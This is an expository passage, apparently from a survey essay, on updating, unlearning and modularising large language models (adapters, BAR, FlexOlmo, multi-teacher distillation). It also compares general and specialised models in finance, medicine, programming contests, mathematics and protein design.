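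Repeated edits can damage a model, though. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) applied this method and a related one many times to the same model. The model slowly lost earlier edits and other abilities, and eventually a single further edit could cripple it. An edit may also fail to update the facts that follow from it. For example, a woman who moves from Google to PepsiCo probably also works in a different city, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing methods often miss such consequences.

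The order in which a model first met its facts affects how easily it learns new ones. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models on invented biographies whose subjects changed jobs and cities over 25 years. Some models saw each person's records in date order and others saw them shuffled. The models trained in date order knew the latest facts well and the older ones badly. They needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer steps to learn a correction or a new person. According to Zhao and Zhu,

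number of steps ≈ knowledge gap / (learning rate × a constant × size of the first gradient)

In the smallest models, date order made the gap 1.27 times as large and the gradient 2.82 times as large. The formula therefore predicts 1.27 / 2.82, or 45 per cent, as many steps. The models needed 51 steps with date order and 88 without it, or 58 per cent as many. A developer can therefore reduce the number of steps an update needs by giving up some knowledge of the past, or try to arrange the data so that the model also retains stable facts. The number of steps doesn't measure whether an update disturbs other facts.

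Removing knowledge is harder than changing it. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text about dangerous biology or hacking. One model's score on questions about hazardous biology fell from 64 per cent to 31 (guessing would give 25), while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 58 to 57. But the model also lost much of its elementary knowledge of virology and computer security, the subjects closest to what the team wanted to remove.

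Even then, the knowledge may still be there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts that unlearning methods had supposedly removed, then tested them on the others. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on those other facts. As with the prover's tool use, training had hidden something without erasing it, which makes an ability easier to restore but harder to remove.

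### What protection costs

The two-weight example shows how the main remedies change a single step. The gradients are again (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), and the step size is 0.1.

| Method | Direction of training | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on A alone | (1, 0) | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| Replay: add B's gradient | (0.4, 0.8) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Remove the part of A's gradient that conflicts with B | (0.64, 0.48) | −0.064 | 0 |
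| Give A and B separate weights | Independent | −0.10 | 0 |

Replay, the mixing of old data with new, lets the network improve on both tasks when they would otherwise conflict, but progress on A is slower, and the developer must pay to process the old data again. The developer must also have that data, which users of an open model usually don't. They can use similar public text or examples generated by the original model instead, but these protect only the abilities they cover.

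The third method needs no old data during training if the developer can work out in advance which directions matter. The technique Red Hat offers does something similar on a large scale. It typically reserves about 70 per cent of the model for existing abilities and trains new ones in the rest. When a LLaMA‑2 model learned eight tasks in a row, the technique raised its final average accuracy from 23.0 to 48.4 per cent. However, reserving most of a model for old skills may leave too little room to learn a very different new one.

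Adapters are small sets of added weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. In Öncel and colleagues' experiments, training sufficiently large adapters taught the model roughly as much news as full training did. The adapters saved memory but no time, because each training step still had to run through the whole model. Their chief advantage for maintenance is that a developer can undo a bad update by removing the adapter.

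An adapter doesn't prevent forgetting if several tasks share it. Nayudu, Nutakki and colleagues (2026), in *CRMA*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on five subjects in turn. Loss on the earlier subjects rose by 43 per cent with one shared adapter, but hardly changed with a separate adapter for each subject. With separate adapters, however, the original weights never improve, so training on legal text can't help with medical text, and the system has to choose the right adapter for each request. The company behind the paper proposes an extra component that continues to learn across subjects. This lowered the loss by only about 2 per cent compared with keeping the base frozen, and the company has withheld some details of how it works. In a test on another model, scores fell by 6.5 points on general knowledge and 10.2 on school maths, so protecting the five subjects hadn't protected the model's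 other abilities.

When abilities have fully separate weights, training one cannot interfere with another, but it cannot improve another either. Wang, Chen and colleagues make this point about BAGEL, since people build combined models partly in the hope that drawing and understanding will improve each other. Developers can still avoid teaching each model ordinary language from scratch by starting from copies of the same general model, as Morrison and colleagues did.

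### How far premise 3 holds

A general model's abilities are coupled, but how tightly depends heavily on the training. The worst damage came from long training on narrow material, or from training on a series of tasks that overwrote the same weights without revisiting the earlier tasks. The coupling was manageable when the new data were broad and overlapped with the old, or when the researchers blended the retrained model with the original. Most of these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights. It isn't clear whether larger models would suffer less, because they have more capacity, or more, because their abilities share more of the network.

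Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that improving one ability will usually ruin others. A weaker version still holds, which is that improving one ability can harm others that developers didn't expect it to affect. Researchers can calculate the dot product for any two tasks they think to compare, but few people would have thought to compare insecure code with advice about marriage. Until developers can predict which abilities a change will affect, they have to test all the ones they care about after every change, which is a lot of work even though many turn out to be fine.

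## Training abilities separately and combining them

If training one ability can damage others, a developer might train each ability separately and combine the results afterwards. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, and in 2026 some developers used one of them to build large models that they released.

### Raffel's proposal

The machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel (2023) complained in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* that pretrained models "are never updated". People download a model, use it as it is, and switch when a better one comes along. Raffel points out that if Python's developers had frozen their first release, the programming language would lack basic features such as true-or-false variables, along with thousands of bug fixes. His complaint fits models that research groups release for others to build on better than it fits commercial products,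 since OpenAI updated GPT‑4o about five times in a year.

Raffel wants large communities to build models as programmers build open-source software, which would require four things that programmers already have:

- **Patches.** A patch to a program lists the few lines that changed. Ordinary training changes every weight, so a patch to a model is as big as the model. Adapters, or mixtures in which only some experts change, would make it smaller.
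- **Merges.** Programmers can usually combine two people's changes to different files. Averaging two separately trained models may leave a worse one, especially if they learned from different kinds of data.
- **Tests.** A maintainer needs a cheap way to decide whether to accept a change. For a model, this also means settling what counts as acceptable.
- **Version numbers.** A "patch release" would alter a few weights without significantly harming any supported task, while a "major release" could replace the whole model.

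Raffel and Kandpal, in *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, presented a tool meant to support this way of working. Such a tool can keep track of changes, but it can't make two changes compatible if they affect the same weights.

### How BAR adds experts to a finished model

Morrison and colleagues came close to Raffel's patches with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They started with a finished chat model of 7 billion weights and gave it four new experts, for maths, code, tool use and safety. The method has four steps:

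1. In each layer, the team keeps the original feed-forward section (the part that a mixture of experts divides) as a frozen "anchor" expert, which is meant to preserve existing abilities. Beside it they place a new expert, whose starting weights come from the model as it was before it learned to chat.
2. They train each new expert in its own two-expert model. For maths and code, this means up to 50 billion tokens of text on the subject, then example answers, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Tool use and safety need only example answers.
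3. They put the anchor and the four new experts into one model. The separate trainings may have changed the layers that all experts share, such as attention, so the team averages the different versions of those layers.
4. They freeze everything except the expert router and train it on 5 per cent of the example answers, drawn from all the subjects.

The team could not make the experts fully independent. When they froze all the shared layers, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, compared with 46.4 when they let the input and output layers change. The frozen layers could not learn the new symbols that mark a call to a tool. Reinforcement learning on maths also made no progress until the team unfroze the shared layers. Morrison and colleagues suggest that an expert's own weights can hold new knowledge, but that new behaviour requires changes elsewhere, particularly in attention. If so, a model's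 behaviour will be harder to separate from the rest of the network than its knowledge.

The separately trained experts still needed replay. Each expert's example answers covered general conversation as well as its own subject. Without the general examples, the maths expert scored 15.7 on chat after this stage instead of 40.9, and even its maths score was lower.

### What BAR gained and lost

The overall scores below are averages over seven categories. The table leaves out two of them, knowledge and reasoning, which changed little.

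| Method | Overall | Chat | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Continued training on the new subjects | 45.3 | 38.8 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 |
| Repeating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on everything | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Full retraining, including the subject texts | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

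BAR's lead over the 47.8 in the third row does not fairly measure the benefit of separation, because that method skipped the long subject texts that BAR's maths and code experts received. Full retraining included those texts, so it is the better comparison. BAR came within 1.4 points of it overall and did better on safety, but was almost 10 points behind on code. Full retraining also beat the code expert tested on its own, which scored 50.4, so training on other subjects may have helped with programming.

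BAR also needs more computation for each answer, because every token passes through all five experts, whereas the retrained model has only one feed-forward section per layer. Using four experts per token lowered BAR's overall score by only about a point, but with three its maths score fell from 56.2 to 19.5.

The chat score fell from 48.9 to 38.7 even though the design has a frozen anchor. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, by 5.7 points, so the new data probably caused more than half of the fall. The rest may come from averaging the shared layers, or from the router sending conversation through experts trained for something else.

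The strongest evidence that BAR helps with maintenance comes from replacing one expert. The team built the combined model with a code expert trained on older data, then swapped in a code expert trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning. The combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category's score fell by more than 0.5 points. This is close to what Raffel meant by a patch release. But the team still retrained the router, and the new expert could affect the others through the averaged layers, so a careful developer would test everything again.

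### Why averaging whole models often fails

A simpler way to combine specialists is to average all their weights, which researchers call model merging. Morrison and colleagues tried this with separately trained dense models. The merged model scored 36.9 overall when the specialists had not been trained on the long subject texts. When they had, it barely worked, scoring 6.5.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail even when both networks compute the same function. Suppose a network has two weights and multiplies its input by *u* and then by *v*. With *u* = 2 and *v* = 3 it multiplies by 6, and with *u* = −2 and *v* = −3 it does the same. But the average of the two networks has *u* = 0 and *v* = 0, so it always outputs zero. If the second network had stayed near the first, at *u* = 2.2 and *v* = 3.1, the average would multiply by about 6.4, roughly midway between the two.

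Averaging is therefore safer when the models haven't moved far apart. Morrison and colleagues think training on the subject texts had moved their specialists too far. Each German medical model that improved after blending had been combined with its own original version, which may be why these models did better.

### What separate training saves

A team that adds twelve abilities one at a time and retrains on all the data so far at each step processes 12 × 13 / 2 = 78 portions of data, compared with 12 if it trains each ability separately.

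That saving depends on the abilities being added one after another. A team that has all twelve sets of data at the start can train on them together once, which takes 12 portions, the same as training separately. Later updates matter more for maintenance, and updating one ability takes 1 portion with separate training and 12 with full retraining.

The real saving is smaller, because training an expert beside a frozen anchor costs more than training a dense model of the original size, and each expert's training repeats general conversation data. The combined model also grows with each expert, which makes it more expensive to run. If the model is popular, this extra expense could cancel the saving. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that replacing the anchor means retraining all the experts. Every expert depends on the anchor as it would on a shared interface, so a team that wants a better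 general model must pay to train all twelve abilities again.

### Experts that can be left out

A developer may also want to remove an ability or the influence of certain data. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed a model for organisations that have useful text but cannot share it. Each organisation takes a copy of a public model, trains one expert on its own text while the public model stays frozen, and shares only the expert.

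The experts must work together without having been trained together. Each has a vector **r**ᵢ that describes its kind of text. For a token with internal representation **x**, the router calculates the score **r**ᵢ · **x** for every expert, with a small penalty for new experts, and uses the experts with the highest scores. An expert's vector is added to the router when the expert is added and deleted when it is removed.

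Training every expert beside the same frozen model keeps the experts compatible with one another. Without this arrangement, a four-expert version averaged 38.8 instead of 46.7.

Shi and colleagues then built a version with a public expert and seven others, including one for news. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks changed little. Because the other experts had never trained on the news collection, removing this one removes all of the collection's influence on the trained experts, which unlearning methods can't guarantee. The model may still reproduce some facts from the collection, though, because other texts may contain them.

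Training the experts separately gives somewhat lower performance than training them jointly on all the data. The four-expert model averaged 47.8 after a little extra router training. A jointly trained mixture scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing, and 51.5 with twice as much, which let it cover all the data. The four-expert model was again weak at code, scoring 17.3 compared with 22.2 and 27.0 for the two jointly trained models.

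BAR and FlexOlmo both rely on people to divide the data into subjects. Modules might instead learn a sensible division during training. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie tested this in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022), using artificial data that followed several known rules. Perfectly specialised modules had clear advantages, but modules that learned their roles through ordinary training specialised only partly. This is consistent with the ordinary mixture-of-experts models whose experts specialise in prepositions and punctuation.

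Wang and colleagues showed with EMO that the boundaries between documents may be enough guidance for training, without subject labels. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and picks the experts with the highest averages as a pool. Each token's eight experts must come from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the finished model can work with subsets of experts of different sizes. The usual rule for spreading work evenly across experts would push the tokens within each document towards different experts, so the team applied it across many documents at once.

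With only an eighth of its experts, EMO lost about 3 points on tests of particular subjects, far less than an ordinary mixture of experts. With all its experts, it scored slightly below an ordinary mixture on four of five groups of tests. On school maths problems, for example, it scored 12.0 compared with 13.9.

These tests show that a subset of experts is enough for a subject, but the other experts may still contain knowledge of it. Someone who wants a model without dangerous biology would need to rule this out, and Wang and colleagues present that kind of control only as a possibility. In a first attempt at modular maintenance, they fine-tuned 32 of EMO's 128 experts separately and put them back. This improved the full model, but not to the level that the 32 experts reached by themselves.

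### Many specialists, one released model

Several developers now train specialists separately, then use distillation to combine their abilities in one model. They don't release the specialists as separate parts. The specialists are called teachers and the final model is called the student.

The developer first trains copies of a general model, each in one subject, usually by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. These copies serve as teachers for a single student model. The student generates an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that subject calculates the probability of each possible next token at every point in the answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Researchers call this on-policy distillation because the student is trained on its own answers.

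DeepSeek (2026), which used the method for its DeepSeek-V4 models, writes the quantity to be minimised as

loss = Σ *w*ᵢ · *D*(student ‖ teacher *i*), summed over the teachers

where *w*ᵢ is the importance of teacher *i* and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's probabilities and the teacher's. Suppose the answer so far is "7 × 8 =". The maths teacher gives "56" a probability of 0.9 and "54" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives each 0.5. Then

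*D* = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, *D* falls to about 0.04.

A student fine-tuned only on answers written by the teachers never practises continuing from its own mistakes, and in a long task one early mistake affects everything after it. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own answers, but it typically gives one score for a whole answer, whereas a teacher supplies a target at every token.

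Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) and KwaiKAT's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describe versions of the same method.

| Model | Teachers | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten | Various subjects, including maths, coding, agent tasks and following instructions |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve | Three for reasoning, five for agents and tools, four for users' preferences and conduct, including safety |
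| Motif 3 | Seven | Six trained by reinforcement learning, and one for software engineering trained by fine-tuning |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Five | Software engineering, tool use, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge |

Developers' reasons for training abilities separately resemble the argument for modular systems. DeepSeek trained its previous model by reinforcement learning on a mixture of subjects. It replaced that stage entirely with distillation, which it says largely avoids the loss of performance that often comes with mixed training or merging weights. KwaiKAT describes a "see-saw effect" in which conventional merging improves one subject and harms another. Upstage says each of its specialist models is best in its own subject but too unbalanced to release.

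The developers still disagree about details. Upstage sends each prompt to exactly one teacher and gives the student no other reward, so training needs only one answer per prompt and the student has no separate reward to exploit. The student then has little chance of surpassing its teachers, which Upstage accepts because it wants the student to match them.

KwaiKAT found that the method can become unstable on long tasks. As the student's answer grows, it may reach a situation that was absent from the teacher's training, where the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide. Training can then swing back and forth or settle confidently on a wrong answer. KwaiKAT first trains the student on answers written by the teachers, so that the models are similar before the student trains on its own answers. It then compares the two models' most likely next tokens at each step. If only 3 of the top 10 match,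 for example, the overlap is 0.3, and that token counts for little or nothing in training. If the overlap stays low, training ignores the rest of the answer.

Upstage reports stable training without these measures. It uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary and argues that these remain well defined even on text the teacher would rarely produce. That is true, but well-defined probabilities can still be poor training targets.

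In their accounts of distillation, DeepSeek, Upstage and KwaiKAT don't compare each teacher's score with the student's in the same subject, so it isn't clear how much ability the student loses. KAT-Coder-V2.5, for example, had a teacher for terminal use but scored 60.7 on a test of terminal tasks, while a rival, GLM-5.2, scored 77.9. Without the teacher's score, an outsider can't tell whether the teacher was weak or the student failed to learn everything from it.

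DeepSeek relies on specialists in training, but it also removed a separate model from its product. Chatbots have to do small jobs before answering, such as deciding whether to search the web, and developers commonly use a second, smaller model for them. DeepSeek instead taught its main model to do these jobs when it receives special markers. This avoids processing the conversation twice and, according to DeepSeek, saves the work of maintaining an extra model.

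### Changing one ability later

Developers train the specialists for such a model separately until the final stage, but all the released model's abilities share the same weights. Developers can still work on the specialists separately, much as programmers could have worked on separate modules that Parnas's proposed tool would have merged only in the running program.

If the student model writes insecure code, its developer can retrain the specialist coding teacher without changing the safety teacher. The developer can also give each teacher the same prompt. If the coding teacher gives the same bad answer, the fault probably began there, and if none of the teachers does, it probably arose in the student. This narrows the search, though it is less precise than finding a faulty line in a program.

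The developer must then transfer the correction to the student, which changes shared weights. Training with the coding teacher alone could make the student forget other things, so the developer has to use the other teachers again. These teachers preserve the earlier behaviour in a form that can correct the student on new prompts. Unlike a tool such as Parnas's, which should preserve exactly what each module does, distillation only approximates the teachers, so the developer has to test every ability again, as after any other change to a general model.

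Distillation also reduces the cost advantage without removing it. Suppose distilling an ability costs a tenth as much as training a specialist in it, which is an assumption for illustration. A team that adds twelve abilities one at a time, and distils all the existing ones again after each addition, pays for 12 trainings and 78 distillations:

12 + 0.1 × 78 = 19.8

Full retraining at each step would take 78 units. A later change to one ability would take 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 2.2 units, compared with 12 for full retraining. The team also has to keep the specialists. Each of Upstage's twelve is as large as the final model, so together they contain about 3 trillion weights.

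Some requests fall within more than one specialty. A request to write a computer virus concerns both coding and safety, but under Upstage's rule only one teacher can respond to it. If that is a coding teacher whose training has weakened its refusals, the student will learn to comply. Developers who train abilities separately therefore still have to decide how those abilities should interact and which teacher should respond to each kind of prompt.

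Removing an ability is harder than with FlexOlmo. Deleting a specialist after distillation has no effect on the student, which has already learned from it. The developer would have to go back to an earlier version of the student and distil again without that specialist. Even then, the general model that the student started from may have some of the unwanted ability.

Replacing that general model takes the most work. When Upstage moved from Solar Open 1 to Solar Open 2, it could reuse only 5.7 billion weights, or 2.3 per cent of the new model, from shared parts such as attention and the vocabulary. It discarded the old mixture's 128 routed experts because they had no clear counterparts among the new model's 320. In a test on a slightly smaller model, the reused weights cut the data needed to reach a certain loss from 21.5 billion tokens to 12.6 billion. The advantage was still growing at that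 point, but a saving of 9 billion tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 12 trillion used in the full pre-training.

Old specialists could in principle teach a new student with a different internal structure, because distillation compares only the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. Both would need the same vocabulary, which Upstage kept unchanged. But a student that only imitates old specialists is unlikely to surpass them, which defeats much of the purpose of a new model. Upstage trained twelve specialists from its new model.

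## Comparisons of general and specialised models on the same tasks

Developers such as Upstage train specialised models but release one general model, so their results don't show which kind does better at the same task. Premise 4 is that specialised parts can match a general model's performance. If they can't, buyers may accept difficult maintenance to get better answers. Many researchers have given both kinds of model the same tests, but the models usually differ in more than breadth. One may be newer, larger, trained on more data, or equipped with tools the other lacks.

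### What the Bitter Lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. But as computing gets cheaper, this built-in knowledge gets in the way of search and learning, the two methods that make the best use of the added computing power. In 1997, a program that searched enormous numbers of moves beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision.

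Sutton's essay argues against building human knowledge into AI systems by hand, though people often cite it against specialised models in general. The machine that beat Kasparov used special hardware and software for chess. AlphaZero, a later system from DeepMind, applied one learning method to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but trained a separate network for each. By Sutton's standard, AlphaZero is a success for general methods, even though each network could play only one game. The essay is therefore a good argument against a modular system whose designers write rules for how each part should reason, but a much weaker one against a specialised model that learned its task from data.

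Sutton says that built-in knowledge helps in the short term and then falls behind. Something similar has happened to several models trained for one field.

### Finance: BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial company Bloomberg announced its own language model in March 2023. According to *BloombergGPT* (2023), the model had 50.6 billion weights and learned from 569 billion tokens, a mixture of financial and general text. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its weights multiplied by its tokens, which allows a comparison with two general models of the time:

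| Model | Weights (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Computation compared with BloombergGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 | 472 | 0.33 |
| BloombergGPT | 50.6 | 569 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.82 |

BloombergGPT beat GPT-NeoX at judging whether financial text was positive or negative, but it was also trained with three times as much computation. Its win over BLOOM, a general model with 3.5 times as many weights, is better evidence that training on financial text helped. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights* (2025) reports both results, and also reports that BLOOM and the even larger PaLM did better than BloombergGPT on general tests.

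GPT-4 came out in the same month as BloombergGPT. On ConvFinQA, which asks a series of questions about figures in company reports, GPT-4 scored between 69 and 76 per cent without any worked examples. BloombergGPT scored 43 per cent, slightly below the 47 per cent that ordinary people scored, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025). However, OpenAI had almost certainly used far more computation, and it didn't publish GPT-4's size or training data. ConvFinQA also depends heavily on arithmetic and on following a chain of questions, which broad training may teach better than financial news does.

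Despite this result, *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) still credits BloombergGPT with proving that specialised models are more effective for financial tasks. This claim reasonably summarises the sentiment tests against the general models of early 2023, but it doesn't hold for ConvFinQA and isn't evidence about the general models of 2026.

### Medicine: the same model with and without medical training

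The fairest comparisons come from medicine, because many medical models are general models trained further on medical text. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten such language models with the general models they came from. The two models in each pair had the same structure and size, and any inequality favoured the medical model, which had extra data and computation.

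On questions about doctors' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better than the general one in 26.7 per cent of comparisons, significantly worse in 56.7 per cent, and statistically tied in the rest. When the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on exam-style questions, the medical models were more accurate, but by only 1.6 per cent on average. Fine-tuning on questions about doctors' notes gave them no advantage.

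Earlier studies had reported larger benefits from extra medical training, partly because of how they wrote their prompts. Models are sensitive to wording, and a prompt that suits a new medical model may not suit the general model it was built from. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately. They also suggest that the general models may already have read much of the same medical text, in which case the extra training mostly repeated what they had already learned.

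Later medical models have gained more over their base models. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports relative gains of about 17 per cent for MedGemma-4B and 20 per cent for BioMed-R1-8B, which would raise a score of 40 to about 47 or 48. Qwen3-8B, a general model with no medical tuning, had the highest average in the whole comparison, and a version of Qwen3 half that size beat several larger medical models. Choosing a better general model improved scores more than medical training did.

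Doctors' preferences in 2026 favoured a specialist, however. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, compared OpenEvidence, a clinical question-answering product, with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The 620 questions came from doctors at work, and 149 practising doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, this was:

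| System | Wins minus losses, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 |

OpenEvidence had a larger lead on source quality, at 38.8 points. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, it won 45.0 per cent of the accuracy comparisons, lost 14.7 per cent and tied the rest.

The general models were current, so the specialist did not win merely by being newer. But OpenEvidence sent out the surveys and supplied the questions, which came from its own users. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among the rest. On questions from HealthBench, a separate test, its lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points. GPT-5.5 was also at a disadvantage because doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and its answer was the shorter one in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons.

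Feng and colleagues attribute the result to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They compared a whole product with general models, so the result doesn't show whether specialised weights contributed anything. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites another evaluation as finding the opposite, with three general models beating two specialised clinical tools, including on real questions from clinicians. In medicine, whether a specialised system beats a general model seems to depend on the product and on who asks the questions.

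### Programming contests: o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI built a specialist and then overtook it with a general model within months. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes both. The specialist, o1-ioi, began as the general model o1. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students:

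1. Split each problem into the subtasks for which the contest awards points.
2. Generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. Run the programs on test inputs written by the model, and group those that give identical outputs.
4. Rank the groups with a learned score and penalties for failed tests, then submit up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants.

At the 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Fifty programs chosen at random would have scored 156, so the selection procedure designed for the contest added 57 points. The later model o3 had no such procedure but scored 395.64 on the same problems with the same limit on submissions, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. OpenAI generated about 1,000 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

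Ratings on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, separate the effects of each step:

| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, after extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by 541 points, about half the 1,051 points gained by moving from o1 to o3, the next general model. Most of the 541 points came from choosing among programs, and only 134 came from the extra training.

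The comparison was uneven because o3 was newer and OpenAI had given it more reinforcement learning. The version that attempted the IOI problems also had more recent training data, although that data ended before the contest. o3 had also learned to do some of what o1-ioi's designers had built by hand. For a difficult problem, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs. This fits Sutton's argument well. But OpenAI did not report a specialised version of o3, so the experiment doesn't show that specialisation had stopped being useful.

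Hand-designed selection remained useful for weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, applied a similar procedure to gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, and reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 contest. Such a procedure is separate from the model's weights, so a developer can keep it when a better model arrives, or drop it if the new model no longer needs it. By 2026 general models were also strong at practical programming. GLM-5.2, for example, did much better than KwaiKAT's coding model on terminal tasks, though the comparison did not control for size or training.

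### Mathematics: from special provers to general models

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind used two specialised systems, AlphaProof for most subjects and AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some of the solutions took days. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. The results show an improvement but not its size, because the problems differed between the two years and the companies didn't publish how much computation they used.

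General models then moved on to research problems. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean community certified it as correct. The division of labour had changed since AlphaProof, with a general model finding the argument and a proof checker as the specialised component. The checker is an ordinary program that needs no strategy for finding proofs.

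Among smaller models, the specialised Goedel-Prover could write valid Lean proofs where the general Qwen3 model almost always failed. A team limited to models of that size would therefore still want the specialist, even though it has lost other abilities.

### Where specialists remain ahead

Chess engines are the clearest example of specialised systems that general models have not replaced. Stockfish, a free program, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary laptop and plays far better than any human. In 2020, its developers began replacing their hand-written rules for judging positions with a small trained network. This change is consistent with the Bitter Lesson, but Stockfish is still only a chess program. A general model can play equally well by running Stockfish, but the result is a modular system that depends on a specialised program.

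General and specialised models have also been compared on predicting the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes. A TM-score measures how closely a predicted structure matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's best internal general model averaged 0.38 when it had only the amino acid sequence, while ESMFold2, a specialised model, averaged 0.93. Both results are from late 2026, so the gap doesn't come from comparing an old general model with a new specialised one.

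A specialised model for a simple, fixed task can also be extremely small, which leaves little reason to run a large language model for that task alone. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) started with a network of 2,400 internal units that recognised handwritten digits with 98.7 per cent accuracy. When they cut it down to recognise only even digits, it could reach 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 units.

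### Protein design, a mixed case

The comparison between general and specialised models is less settled for designing new proteins. A common task is to make a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule involved in disease. In November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which describes how its general models design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. This was a change of approach for OpenAI, which had earlier trained a specialised protein model, GPT-4b micro.

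In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids, and two others, Boltz-2 and ESMFold2, filtered the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets. The general model designed the shapes, a task people might have expected to need a specialised model, but the success rate is the combined result of all four models.

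The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compares this with the 19 per cent in the original report on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. Other published rates are higher:

- Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview install and run open-source protein models. Their researchers had written practical knowledge of such projects into one prompt, but made no design decisions. 354 of 1,320 designs bound, or 27 per cent.
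- NVIDIA reports 63.5 per cent for its specialised model Proteina-Complexa on one target, PDGFR, and 40 to 50 per cent for some other kinds of binder.

Targets differ so much in difficulty that these numbers don't give a fair ranking of the systems. In OpenAI's experiment, one target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes and another for only one. Adaptyv Bio, a laboratory that tested Claude's designs, also found that success varied widely between targets. A fair test would give every system the same targets, number of attempts and filters.

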